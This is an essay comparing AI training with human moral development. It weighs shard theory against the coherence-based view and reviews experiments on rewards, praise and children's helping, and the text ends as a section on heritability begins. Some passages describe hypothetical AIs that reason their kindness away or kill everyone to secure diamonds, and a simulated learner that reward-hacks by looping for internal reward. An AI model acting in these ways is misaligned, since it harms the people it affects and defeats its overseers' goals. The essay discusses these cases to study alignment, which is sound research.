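# What human moral development shows about whether trained kindness survives growing intelligence

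## The question and the two human comparisons

Moral development is the process by which people come to care about others and hold themselves to standards of conduct. Parents might praise a three-year-old girl whenever she shares her toys. By thirty, she will have learned to earn money, manage other people, argue her way out of blame and keep a secret for years. If she still shares, the early praise may be the reason, or she may have inherited an easy temper from the same parents, or she may have worked out as a teenager that generous people get more invitations.

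Developers train an AI system while it is still weak enough to correct, and they hope the considerateness they instil will continue to govern it when it is far more capable. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, look to humans for evidence about this hope. Few minds have been observed all the way from weak to capable, and humans are the best documented of them. The researchers disagree about whether to compare AI training to the upbringing of one child or to the evolution of the species.

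### Upbringing and evolution

The best-known statement of the case for upbringing is *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum. Quintin Pope was a doctoral student in computer science and Alex Turner a postdoctoral researcher in AI safety. They started from the observation that human learning within a lifetime is the only known process that reliably produces capable minds that care about things in the world, reconsider what they care about and, at least some of the time, care about each other. It does so across very different genes, cultures and life histories. The upbringing comparison is the argument that training an AI resembles this process, so kindness reinforced early could last in an AI as it sometimes does in a person.

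"At least some of the time" is a modest claim, and Turner explicitly declined to infer that AI systems will turn out well because people do. He was interested in the mechanism. If some people care about others for their own sake, something caused them to, and engineers might copy the parts of that process that matter. Pope gave a further reason for copying it in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. Nobody has a full list of what matters in human values, he argued, so an AI should form its values in the human way as far as possible. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but it misses the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint, so someone unsure which features matter does better to repeat the process that made the painting.

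The evolution comparison instead likens AI training to natural selection. Selection favoured whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Yet it produced people who do not aim for that and who use contraception. Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the example of food on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A liking for sugar and fat led human ancestors to eat well, but once their descendants could make Oreos and Doritos, the same liking led them to eat badly. A small gap between what people pursued and what selection favoured grew large as their options multiplied. If the comparison holds, which is disputed, a young AI's helpful behaviour could be like that taste for sugar and fat, matching what its trainers want only until the AI has better options.

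### How reinforcement could build a value

Shard theory is the attempt by Pope, Turner and their collaborators to explain how a lifetime of rewards produces values. It relies mainly on reinforcement, in which a consequence such as praise or a treat makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) illustrates this with a baby and a lollipop. On this account, the newborn's cortex starts out wired more or less at random, so the baby's first deliberate-looking movements are random too, but the genes do specify simple reward circuits beneath the cortex. When a lollipop eventually lands on the baby's tongue, the sugar activates one of those circuits, and the brain strengthens whatever computations were running shortly before, perhaps everything from the last thirty seconds.

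This is a crude way to assign credit. The sugar circuit cannot recognise a lollipop, and it strengthens stray twitches along with the useful reaching. But over many rewards the twitches gain little, because they seldom precede the next lollipop, whereas reaching when a red disc is in view often does. Other behaviour becomes linked to the reaching. If crying brings an adult close enough for the baby to see the lollipop, crying is strengthened too. As the child learns where lollipops are and how to get them, the responses grow into a larger bundle that can draw on this knowledge and, later, on planning. The bundle is a shard, an influence on choice that certain situations activate.

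The child in this story ends up wanting lollipops rather than wanting the reward circuit to fire. The reward strengthened the thoughts that came before it, and those were about red discs and reaching, not about the circuit. Pope and colleagues suggest this is one reason most adults would refuse a wire that directly stimulated the brain's pleasure centres.

A friendship can grow in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a person whose reward centre responds to a friend's smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. What the girl who shares her toys learned from praise would depend a good deal on where her attention was. She may have become a little more inclined to care about the other child if she was watching that child's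 face when the praise came, or she may have learned to share in front of her mother if she was watching her mother instead.

Shard theorists apply the word "value" to any influence of this kind, including a taste for doughnuts. A stricter sense is more useful for discussing kindness. In this sense, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge new options, including options never met in training. A habit is a learned response triggered by a situation, and it persists for a time even after the person stops wanting its result. The lollipop story explains habits easily but is harder to apply to values, and Udell wrote that the theory would probably not pan out.

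Its most questionable assumption is that the cortex starts out blank. Pope conceded on AXRP that genes lay down the cortex's initial structure, but held that this structure contains little information about behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page of the online companion to their book. They argue that babies are not blank slates and that the lessons that work on a child work because of what the child brings to them. How much the lollipop story can explain therefore depends partly on how much of kindness is inherited.

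### What each view predicts for kindness

When many separate influences shape a mind's choices, they sometimes conflict. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an example in *AGI 08 Talk: The Basic AI Drives* (2009). A machine built to play both chess and checkers must decide before each action how much each game counts. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals, and pointed to the economists' utility function, which gives every outcome a number on a single scale, as the way to record the result. The coherence-based view generalises from this example. It holds that a sufficiently capable mind reworks its conflicting drives into a consistent set of goals, and that dispositions from early training may not survive this process.

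Nate Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, applied the idea to kindness. He imagined an AI that training has made considerate, but only when it reasons about particular people. When it reasons about strategy in the abstract, it recommends much harsher conduct. Once the AI notices the discrepancy, it could extend its consideration to the abstract cases, or it could decide that the strategic reasoning was right, remove the consideration and keep its partners cooperative by some other means. "The desirable properties likely get shredded under reflection", Soares wrote. He called his scenarios individually implausible, but argued more generally that small differences in how a mind settles its conflicts lead to large differences in how it finally behaves.

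The stronger drive does not always win. Soares described a person who greatly enjoys sneering at opponents but has a faint doubt about it, and who gives it up after reflection. Reflection favours kindness here, but a faint doubt about kindness might lead someone to give that up in the same way.

Shard theorists accept that capable minds become more coherent. Udell thought that shards that bargained perfectly with one another would together look much like a single utility function. The disagreement is over whether early kindness keeps any influence in the result. Turner's contribution to the series describes an AI whose trainers reward it for approaching diamonds while it is still simple. By the time it can examine and alter itself, it judges plans partly by how many diamonds they lead to. It rejects a plan that would make it care less about diamonds, because that plan would lead to fewer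 of them. The hopeful prediction is that an AI whose kindness is strong enough to steer its self-examination will likewise reject changes that would weaken that kindness.

In the same story, Turner's AI also picks up a concern for human approval, but training seldom reinforces it. The concern stays weak, and the AI kills everyone to secure its diamonds. Turner allowed this ending because the exercise was only about diamonds. Shard theory therefore predicts that kindness will survive if training has reinforced it strongly and in many kinds of situations, but gives little reason to expect this of kindness that was reinforced only occasionally. On the coherence-based view, even strong early kindness may not survive, because its survival depends on the other parts of the mind that judge it.

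Most people would ruin their shoes to pull a drowning child from a pond, but few send the price of the shoes to save a child abroad. Pope and colleagues explain this difference by noting that people were rewarded for helping face to face, so a visible child moves them most. Soares imagined an AI that discovers a similar limit, that it is nice only to humans in front of its camera, and resolves the inconsistency by ceasing to be nice at all. A fair test between the two expectations, at least for humans, is what adults do when they notice that their own kindness stops at the people they can see.

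Human evidence cannot settle the question for AI, and evidence that kindness fades would matter more than evidence that it lasts. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some people resolve their inner conflicts in favour of kindness, and that this is arguably more common among more intelligent and wiser people. They regard this as a fact about some humans, not a law of minds in general; a serial killer who grew cleverer and more disciplined would probably be more dangerous. A finding that thoughtful adults keep their childhood kindness would therefore not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's view of AI. The opposite finding would badly weaken the upbringing comparison, since kindness would have failed to last in the case that is supposed to give hope.

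### Three meanings of "survive"

A claim that childhood kindness survives can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The least demanding form of survival is that the behaviour continues without supervision. The woman of thirty leaves half the cake for her flatmate although nobody will praise her for it and nobody would know if she ate it. Behaviour that at first depended on others' approval has come to depend on her own motives, a change psychologists call internalisation. To test for it, researchers remove the reward or the audience and see whether the kind acts continue. If they do, that is evidence of survival. The test needs time, because a habit can continue for a while after the reward stops, even if the person doesn't value kindness.

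She might also remain kinder than other people of her age. This is rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep their position relative to others on a trait over time. A clear positive correlation between kindness at three and at thirty would be evidence that kindness survives, and a correlation near zero would be evidence against it. But the order could stay the same even if everyone in her nursery class became half as generous. A stable order also does not show that praise produced it, since genes or a home that never changed much would have the same effect.

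Endorsement is the most important meaning for the argument about AI. Reflection here means deliberately examining one's own values and keeping, revising or dropping them. Pope suggested on AXRP that people can tell their values from their other traits by asking which changes they would welcome. A programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript would gladly take a pill that improved their JavaScript until it was the stronger of the two, but wants to go on being a good person. Kindness survives in this sense if the woman has examined it, decided to keep it, and applies it when she uses powers that nobody trained her to use, such as those of a landlord or a manager who can dismiss staff. It fails if she reasons her way out of it, or if she is kind only to people who can repay her or make trouble for her. Most adults live among others of roughly equal strength who can punish bad behaviour,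 so those who gain real power over others are the closest human parallel to a highly capable AI.

A manager can be generous to friends out of habit, and more generous than most former classmates from thirty years ago, yet still conclude after some thought that kindness is foolish. The coherence-based view is mainly a prediction about whether reflection leads people to that conclusion. Evidence on how people behave unsupervised, and on whether they keep their rank among their peers, tests it only indirectly.

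### Correlation, effect size and heritability

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Suppose five children, ranked from most to least generous at age three, are Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve. If Ada and Ben have swapped places by age thirty, and so have Cleo and Dan, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.8. If the order at thirty is instead Ben, Dan, Ada, Eve, Cleo, the correlation is 0.3. In a large group with bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60 of every 100 children in the more generous half at three are still in that half at thirty, compared with 50 by chance. With a correlation of 0.8, about 80 are.

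An effect size measures how big a difference is, in a unit that allows comparison between studies. Suppose researchers give each child ten stickers and count how many the child gives to a stranger. Children who went through a kindness programme give away 6 on average, and other children give 5. The standard deviation, which measures how much children vary around their group's average, is 2 in both groups. The effect is (6 − 5) / 2, or 0.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child from the programme gives more stickers than about 69 per cent of the other children do.

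Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If kindness scores correlated at 0.5 between identical twins and at 0.3 between fraternal twins, the gap of 0.2 would reflect half of the genetic contribution, and doubling it would give a heritability of 0.4. This calculation assumes, among other things, that the surroundings that affect kindness are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. A heritability of 0.4 does not mean that genes supply 40 per cent of any one girl's kindness, or that her parents' praise was wasted. If every parent in a town began to praise sharing to the same degree, children might share more on average while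 heritability rose, because differences in praise would no longer add to the differences between children.

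## How rewards and explanations turn kindness into a lasting motive

If reinforcement builds kindness the way shard theorists describe, children rewarded for a kind act should later do more kind acts. Psychologists have tested this with prizes and praise, and found that the two have different effects.

### Prizes for helping

In Warneken and Tomasello's *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), an experimenter sat at a desk, dropped a pen or a ball of paper and strained to reach it, and the toddler could hand it back. Each time they helped, she gave a third of the 36 children a toy cube to drop into a machine that jingled. She held out the cube while she was still reaching and said, "For this, you get a cube." She thanked and praised another third. She took the object from the rest without a word and went on working. Once a child had helped five times, she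 dropped different objects and no longer responded to help from children in any group. By then an assistant had put a musical toy with flashing lights in the opposite corner, so a child who was playing with it had to stop to help.

Children who had earned cubes now helped on 53 per cent of trials, compared with 81 per cent for those who had heard praise and 89 per cent for those whom the experimenter had ignored. These percentages are rough because each group had only twelve children, but chance would seldom produce so wide a gap between the cube group and the others. The cubes weakened the inclination to help but did not destroy it, since all but two of the 36 children still helped at least some of the time.

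When the rewards stopped, the children who had earned cubes fell well below the level of the ignored children. Plain reinforcement should only have returned them to that level, where they would have been without the reward. Psychologists call the extra drop the overjustification effect. Someone who already enjoys an activity gets an outside reason for it, comes to treat it as a means to the reward, and loses interest when the reward stops. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett demonstrated the effect in 1973 with nursery-school children who liked drawing. Those who drew for a promised certificate later spent about half as much of their free time drawing as those who had drawn without a reward. Children who received the certificate as a surprise did not lose interest.

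The toddler result applies only to children who were already willing to help, because children had to help five times to reach the final phase. Thirteen other toddlers never helped, most of them because they would not leave their parent's side. Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge that a reward might have got such children to start helping.

It is harder to say why the rest were so willing to help. Toddlers start helping at about 14 to 18 months, according to *The roots of human altruism* (2008), a review by the same two psychologists. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that toddlers, unlike older children and adults, help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them. A child of 14 months has had few chances to earn praise for handing back a dropped pen, which makes it less likely that rewards such as lollipops taught the child to help. Still, a few smiles from a parent may be enough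 to teach a baby something, and heredity may explain the rest.

A child gives up more by sharing than by picking up a pen. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, had each of 96 children pull a rope with a hand puppet to release four marbles. Three marbles rolled to the child and one to the puppet. In the first of two studies, the puppet offered a small gift, such as a balloon, for one of the child's marbles, praised the child for sharing, or took the marble without doing either. Once the gifts stopped, the children who had received them shared fewer marbles than the others.

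These children may only have been retaliating against a puppet that had stopped rewarding them, so in the second study the experimenter gave the gifts and then left the room. The effect on marbles was weaker and, by itself, fell just short of statistical significance. In a final task, where each child could give away up to six stickers, the rewarded children this time gave about as many as the others, although it took more begging to get them to give.

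Rewards reduced sharing most clearly in a situation where nobody had ever rewarded it. The experimenter gave the child three dice and the puppet one, with no joint work beforehand. Over both studies, the rewarded children had 96 chances to even things up by giving the puppet a die, and did so once. The other children gave a die about 30% of the time.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, Zapata Ramírez (2024) repeated the helping experiment with 51 four-year-olds in Medellín, Colombia, using toy banknotes as the reward, and found no harm. All 18 children who had received banknotes helped on all nine later trials. But so did 28 of the 30 children in the other groups who reached that phase, so the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. The experimenter also produced each banknote only after the child had helped, whereas the German toddlers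 saw the cube in advance. The first banknote was therefore a surprise, and the drawing experiment suggests that surprise rewards do little harm.

A child's earlier experience of rewards may matter too. Zapata Ramírez recounts a 1989 experiment in which Richard Fabes and colleagues had schoolchildren sort coloured paper to help children in hospital. Prizes reduced later helping mainly among children whose mothers approved of using rewards at home. Children whose mothers disliked rewards sorted about as much paper with or without a prize.

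### The dispute over rewards

These experiments are part of a wider argument about intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because the activity itself is satisfying. In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments on how rewards affect it. Their main measure was how much people chose to keep doing the activity in a free period after the rewards had ended. Tangible rewards lowered this by 0.34 standard deviations on average, and by 0.40 when people were rewarded just for taking part. Unexpected rewards had no reliable effect.

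Cameron and Pierce (1996) had already read the evidence differently. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, they defended their analysis of about 100 studies, which found that rewards did harm only under narrow conditions that a teacher or parent can easily avoid. When Cameron renewed her criticism, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that her group's analyses contained errors. Cameron and her colleagues later analyzed dull and interesting tasks separately, and found that rewards raised people's interest in the dull ones.

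A newer analysis of 142 randomised experiments, *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), produced results closer to Deci's. Tangible rewards reduced free-choice behaviour, with an effect size of −0.39. If the behaviour follows a bell-shaped distribution, the average rewarded person falls below about 65 per cent of unrewarded people. The effect almost vanished when the rewards were unexpected, and it was much weaker when researchers asked people how interested they were instead of watching what they did.

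The two camps agree more than their tone suggests. Both find that promising a tangible reward can reduce motivation for an activity a person already enjoys, which was the situation of the toddlers who earned cubes. Neither shows that rewards do harm when a child has no kindness to begin with. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* reports that nearly all the experiments in the larger literature used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, so it is unclear how far their results apply to kindness. The evidence on kindness itself comes from a few small experiments, most of which tested for an effect within minutes of the last prize.

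### Praise for the act and for the child

Most parents rely more on praise than on prizes, and praise also better fits the example of the girl who shares her toys. Deci, Koestner and Ryan's 1999 analysis found that positive feedback raised free-choice motivation by 0.33 standard deviations on average, a figure that Lehtivuori reproduced exactly. The effect was 0.43 for college students but only 0.11 for children, too small to distinguish from zero. Praise did not raise helping or sharing in the German experiments either, although many of those children already helped or shared so often that they had little room to improve.

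The effect of praise seems to depend on how children interpret it. In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (2002), Henderlong and Lepper concluded from a review that sincere praise helps most when it credits something the child can control and leaves the child feeling free to choose. Praise that compares the child with others is less useful.

In 1980, Joan Grusec and Erica Redler compared two kinds of praise. They had children win tokens in a game and prompted them to give some to poor children. They then told some of the children that giving was a nice and helpful thing to do, and told others that they were nice and helpful people. A third group gave but heard no comment. Both kinds of praise raised giving soon afterwards. On later occasions that called for a different kind of generosity, eight-year-olds praised for their character were more generous than those praised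 only for the act. Neither kind of praise carried over well in children of five or six, but both did in children of about ten.

*Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* found a similar contrast with littering. Experimenters repeatedly told some fifth graders that they were neat and tidy people and told others that they ought to be. The children told they were already tidy changed their behaviour considerably more.

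Kindness might outgrow its training if a child comes to believe she is a helpful person. Praise for sharing marbles is only about marbles, but this belief lets her ask what a helpful person would do in a hospital, or in an office twenty years later. Christopher Bryan, Allison Master and Gregory Walton (2014) found that children aged three to six helped more after an adult talked about "being a helper" than after the adult talked about "helping". But when Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues (2020) let children fail in their attempts to help, they found that talk of being a helper could backfire. A child who takes each act as evidence about her character may see even a spilt drink as a sign that she isn't helpful.

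Choice also matters. Dewar (2020) describes an experiment in which Nadia Chernyak and Tamar Kushnir gave stickers to children aged three to five and introduced a sad puppet. They told some children to give the sticker away and let others choose whether to. The children told to give theirs away were less likely to share later. Only a child who had a choice could conclude that she had wanted to give.

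### Habits, goals and the devaluation test

A child who shares without supervision could be acting from habit or pursuing something she wants. The psychologist Fiery Cushman explained the difference in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), using ideas from the study of learning in animals and machines. A habit relies on the value that past rewards have given an action in a particular situation. The child offers a toy when another child reaches out because doing so feels right, and she does not need to predict the result. Under goal-directed control, she offers the toy because she expects it to cheer up her friend and wants that to happen.

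An action done for its result and one done from habit look identical as long as the action keeps producing the result. Researchers can tell them apart by making the result unwanted, which is called devaluation. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then let the rats eat pellets away from the lever and injected them with a drug that made them sick, so they came to dislike the pellets. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no pellets, so the rats could rely only on what they had already learned. Rats that had made about 100 rewarded presses in training now pressed less, as they would if they were pressing to get pellets, but rats that had made about 500 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the pellets.

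Long training therefore turned a goal into a habit, at least in rats. The evidence in humans is mixed. Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty (2009) found that people who had pressed buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing after they had eaten their fill. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported that five attempts to produce habits in people through extra training all failed.

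Age matters too. Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson (2008) taught young children to touch pictures on a screen to see video clips, then bored them with one of the clips. Children older than about two touched the picture for that clip less often afterwards, but younger children did not. If the same holds for kindness, reinforcement might produce something like a habit in a one-year-old, which the child would soon begin to reconsider based on its results.

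A devaluation test of kindness would make a familiar kind act useless to the person it is supposed to help. Alia Martin and Kristina Olson (2013) came close to this with three-year-olds. An adult who wanted to pour water asked the child for a particular cup, which was broken. Many children ignored the request and brought a working cup. Children were more willing to hand over the broken cup when the adult wanted it only to trace or cut out a circle, since it would still work for that. If they had been acting out of a habit of fetching what adults ask for, they would have brought the broken cup both times.

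An experiment by Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello (2012) supports the same conclusion. They measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while the children watched an adult who needed help. The children's pupils shrank about as much when someone else helped the adult as when they did so themselves, and stayed wide when nobody helped. This suggests that the children wanted the adult to get help, whoever provided it. A wish for credit, or an urge to carry out a practised action, would not explain why their pupils shrank when someone else helped.

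But adults keep some moral responses that resemble habits. Cushman and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to perform pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter. The volunteers knew nobody would get hurt, yet their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it or performed a nonviolent action that took the same effort. In a 2013 paper, Cushman took this as a sign that part of people's aversion to violence attaches to the action itself and doesn't depend on expecting harm.

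Someone can be goal-directed without being kind. A politician who visits a hospital for the photographs, for example, is pursuing a goal flexibly. The devaluation test therefore has to remove each result that might be the real aim. Continuing to visit without cameras is better evidence that the politician cares about the patients, and stopping when they ask for quiet is even stronger evidence.

### Reward as a message

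People often use praise and blame to communicate, whereas the shard theorists' account treats praise as something that acts on the child's brain. Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman, Michael Littman and Joseph Austerweil examined this use in *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). In one task, participants taught a virtual dog to follow a path to a door and stay out of a garden.

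A teacher who wants to reinforce the right route must make sure no other route earns more. Suppose the dog gets one point for stepping onto the path and loses half a point for stepping off it. The dog can then keep stepping off and on again, gaining half a point each time, and never reach the door. Participants' feedback tended to create loops like this because they rewarded a step in the right direction even when the dog had just undone an earlier one. This works poorly as reinforcement, but it makes sense as a way to tell the dog that it is now going the right way. Over three sets of experiments, Ho and colleagues found that participants had a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate.

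If parents do the same, a child who hears "well done" has to work out what her mother means. This may help explain why cubes and praise affected the toddlers so differently. A child given a cube may conclude that picking up pens is a job, while a child who is praised may conclude that it was a nice thing to do. Ho and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the finding that promised rewards do the most harm, since a child who is promised a reward knows in advance that the act is part of an exchange.

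A child can understand what her parents want without wanting it herself. A clever child may know that her mother approves of sharing, and still share only when her mother is in the room.

### Willing and grudging compliance

Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist at the University of Iowa, found a way to observe this difference in very young children. She had mothers ask their children to put away a pile of toys and forbid them to touch some especially attractive toys on a low shelf. Some children tidied eagerly and moved from one toy to the next without reminders, which Kochanska called committed compliance. Others could put away just as many toys, but they worked only while their mother kept prompting and drifted off when she stopped. Kochanska called this situational compliance.

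Kochanska and Nazan Aksan (1995) studied 103 mothers with children aged about two to three and a half. Children who had shown more committed compliance kept to their mother's rules better when left alone with the forbidden toys, but situational compliance had no such link. Kochanska, Katherine Coy and Kathleen Murray (2001) found the same pattern in 108 children followed from 14 to 45 months. They also found that children were much better at not touching something attractive than at keeping up a tedious task. Kindness often requires the harder of the two, since caring for a sick friend, for example, means continuing to help as well as avoiding harm.

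Kochanska (2002) studied what connects toddlers' willing compliance with their later conduct. She used a pair of puppets to ask children of about four and a half how they saw themselves, for instance whether they felt bad after breaking something. Boys who had complied willingly as toddlers were more likely to describe themselves as morally good, which helped account for their keeping rules later. She did not find the same link in girls. The result for boys resembles what Grusec and Redler produced by praising children's character. The boys seem to infer from their willing obedience that they are people who behave well.

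These studies are observational, however. An easy-going child may tidy willingly at two and leave forbidden toys alone at three because of inherited temperament, whatever the mother does. Leaving the toys alone is also a form of obedience, and children can obey cruel rules as well as kind ones.

### Explaining the harm

If rewards alone cannot make a child kind, parents need another way to respond when she hits her brother. The psychologist Martin Hoffman compared three responses. Parents can assert power by shouting, threatening or taking things away. They can withdraw affection. Or they can use what he called induction, which means pointing out what the child's action did to someone else, as in "He's crying because you hurt him."

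Hoffman argued that induction works best. In his account, a parent needs to be firm enough for the child to stop and listen, but not so forceful that she becomes frightened or angry and turns her attention to her own trouble. The explanation then directs her attention to the brother she hit. Because she can feel something of his distress and now understands that she caused it, she feels guilty. Over many such episodes, she remembers that hitting hurts people but forgets who told her so. The next time she is angry, the thought comes to her as her own. This is full internalisation, and it fits the shard theorists' point that what a child learns depends on where her attention is.

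Early evidence came from Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein (1967), who studied American seventh graders. Middle-class children tended to feel more guilt after doing wrong and to treat others more considerately if their mothers relied on induction, and less so if their mothers relied on power. The pattern was much weaker in working-class families.

Current estimates of parenting's effect on kindness are modest. Wong, Konishi and Kong (2021) pooled 124 studies of parenting and children's kind behaviour. Kind behaviour had a correlation of about 0.17 with authoritative parenting, which combines warmth with firm rules and reasons for them, and about −0.11 with authoritarian parenting, which relies on strictness and punishment. A correlation of 0.17 means that about 55 of every 100 children whose parents were in the more authoritative half would be in the kinder half, compared with 50 by chance.

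Even these figures don't isolate the effect of explanations, because authoritative parents differ from others in warmth as well as in giving reasons. Some of the influence also runs from child to parent. A considerate child is easier to reason with, and a child who keeps hitting people can drive a patient parent to shouting.

Explanations also work better on some children than others. Kochanska (1997) found that gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers. In bold toddlers, gentle discipline made little difference, but a secure, responsive relationship with the mother did predict a stronger conscience. Mild discomfort may be enough to make a timid child listen, while a bold child needs another reason to care what her mother thinks.

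Talking about feelings may help before any harm has occurred. Ulber and colleagues cite work by Celia Brownell and colleagues (2013), who recorded parents reading picture books with their toddlers. Toddlers whose parents asked them to name and explain the characters' emotions shared and helped more. Toddlers whose parents did the explaining themselves did not show the same advantage. Causation could again run either way, but the correlation suggests that a child learns more from working out why someone is sad than from being told.

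### An artificial learner whose caregiver leaves

Kochanska's tests show that some children keep to a rule after the parent leaves, and Hoffman proposed an explanation. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's *Value Internalization* (2024) turns one version of that explanation into a computer simulation. The learner is a red arrow on a five-by-five grid, with three obstacles and a green square in random places. The arrow can turn on the spot or move forward, and it loses 0.045 points for each forward move. A caregiver, whose only role is to give rewards, gives it 0.4 points when it reaches the green square.

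The learner adjusts its behaviour to collect as much utility as it can over time, counting later points slightly less than earlier ones. Its utility at each step is

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward or penalty from the world, which here is only the penalty for moving. Rₛ is the reward from the caregiver. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent. Rᵢ is an internal reward that the learner gives itself, and it counts only when P is 0.

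A second neural network produces the internal reward. While the caregiver is present, the learner stores every situation, the action it took and the reward that followed. The network is trained to predict the reward from the situation and action by reducing the squared error, (Rₛ − Rᵢ)². If the caregiver gave 0.4 and the network predicted 0.1, the squared error is 0.09, and the update moves the prediction towards 0.4. Most moves earn nothing from the caregiver, so a network could achieve a low average error by always predicting zero. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner prevented this by training it on a balanced mixture of rewarded and unrewarded moves.

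The caregiver leaves after 6,000 rounds. Suppose the green square is four moves away. With the caregiver present, the trip brings a penalty of 0.18 and a reward of 0.4, a net gain of 0.22 before any discount for delay. After the caregiver leaves, a learner without the internal network receives only the penalty. As it keeps learning, it soon stops reaching the square. A learner with an accurate internal reward still gains about 0.22 and continues to reach the square as often as a learner whose caregiver stayed.

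The internal reward also helped in unfamiliar surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners on grids with one obstacle and then, without a caregiver, put them on grids with five. Learners that kept practising with their internal reward did better than those whose behaviour was fixed when the caregiver left, and about as well as those that still received the caregiver's real rewards. A plausible reason is that recognising a good outcome is easier than knowing every step that leads to it. The network has to evaluate only one move at a time, whereas a route must be right from start to finish.

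In another version, closer to kindness, a green player was trying to reach a green square, but a boulder blocked the way. The red learner could move the boulder, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the green player reached the square. After the caregiver left, ordinary learners stopped helping, but learners with the internal reward kept helping on new grids.

A learner that has only partly internalised a reward can end up exploiting it. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal network on only a twelfth of the data, its evaluations were inconsistent. Once on its own, the learner circled in a loop that earned high internal reward without reaching the green square. Its internal reward rose while the number of green squares it reached fell. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a learner succeeds by its own measure but fails at what the measure was supposed to track. Human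 teachers in Ho and colleagues' work accidentally created similar loops. A more capable learner would presumably find such loops sooner.

More experience with the caregiver reduced the danger. Each doubling of the number of rewards cut the network's prediction error about tenfold. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point to another danger, in what the caregiver chooses to reward. A caregiver might naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, because the learner has then done its part of the job. A learner that takes such praise literally will come to value moving boulders, whether or not anyone needs to get past. It doesn't know whom the action is for, which a child learns from Hoffman's explanations.

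The simulation shows that internalisation could work this way, but not that it does in children. Its learner cares about the caregiver's approval because the programmers wrote approval into its utility function. The learner starts with no inclination to help, whereas the German toddlers already had one. It also never considers whether to keep its internal reward, so the simulation doesn't test how reflection would affect that reward.

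### Whether kindness is a reinforced habit

Psychologists once held a view close to the claim that kindness is a reinforced habit. Maccoby's *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children* (1992) traces the decline of simple reinforcement theory and lists research on altruism among the work that seriously weakened it. The toddlers who helped more when the experimenter ignored them than after she had rewarded them are a good example of why.

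Shard theorists can reply that another person's smile or relief can itself be the reward. That could explain how a toddler becomes a more skilful and reliable helper with no adult paying attention. But someone else's relief can reward a child only if the child already cares about that person to some degree. On this account, reinforcement spreads concern for others to new situations, but the origin of that concern remains unexplained.

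The word "habit" fits less well, because three-year-olds who fetch a working cup in place of the broken one are adjusting their help to what another person needs, which a stored response cannot do. The lollipop story also omits the influence of explanations and beliefs about oneself. A writer using the name ErisApprentice made a similar criticism in *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* (2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. ErisApprentice accepts that shard theory resembles conditioning, the learning of responses through reward and association, but objects that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make values less dependent on the situations in which people acquired them.

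The effect of growing capability should depend on whether a child has learned a habit or a concern for others. A habit of sharing toys could last until a woman is thirty and still give her little guidance about whether to dismiss an employee. A concern for how other people fare would apply to that decision at once, and her greater knowledge would help her act on it. The simulation shows that a standard can also guide her in new situations when she learned it from too few cases or learned to attach it to the wrong thing. Her greater skill would then help her satisfy the standard without doing anyone any good.

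Praise for kind acts would be the easiest part of an upbringing for engineers to copy. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that developers already train a reward model on people's ratings of an AI's answers, much as the learner they describe models its caregiver. But in the studies of children, praise alone added little to the kindness of those who were already kind. Kindness tended to last when children already had some concern for others and an adult showed them whom their actions affected and left them room to choose.

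## How much of human kindness is inherited

The toddlers who handed back dropped pens were willing to help before anyone had much chance to reward them for it. If children are born with much of their kindness, a woman who has been kind since the age of three is weak evidence that early praise works. Her parents praised her for sharing, but they also gave her their genes, and an engineer who copied only the praise might get a very different result. Researchers can't separate the two influences in an ordinary family, because the same parents supply both, but they can do so by studying twins and adopted children.

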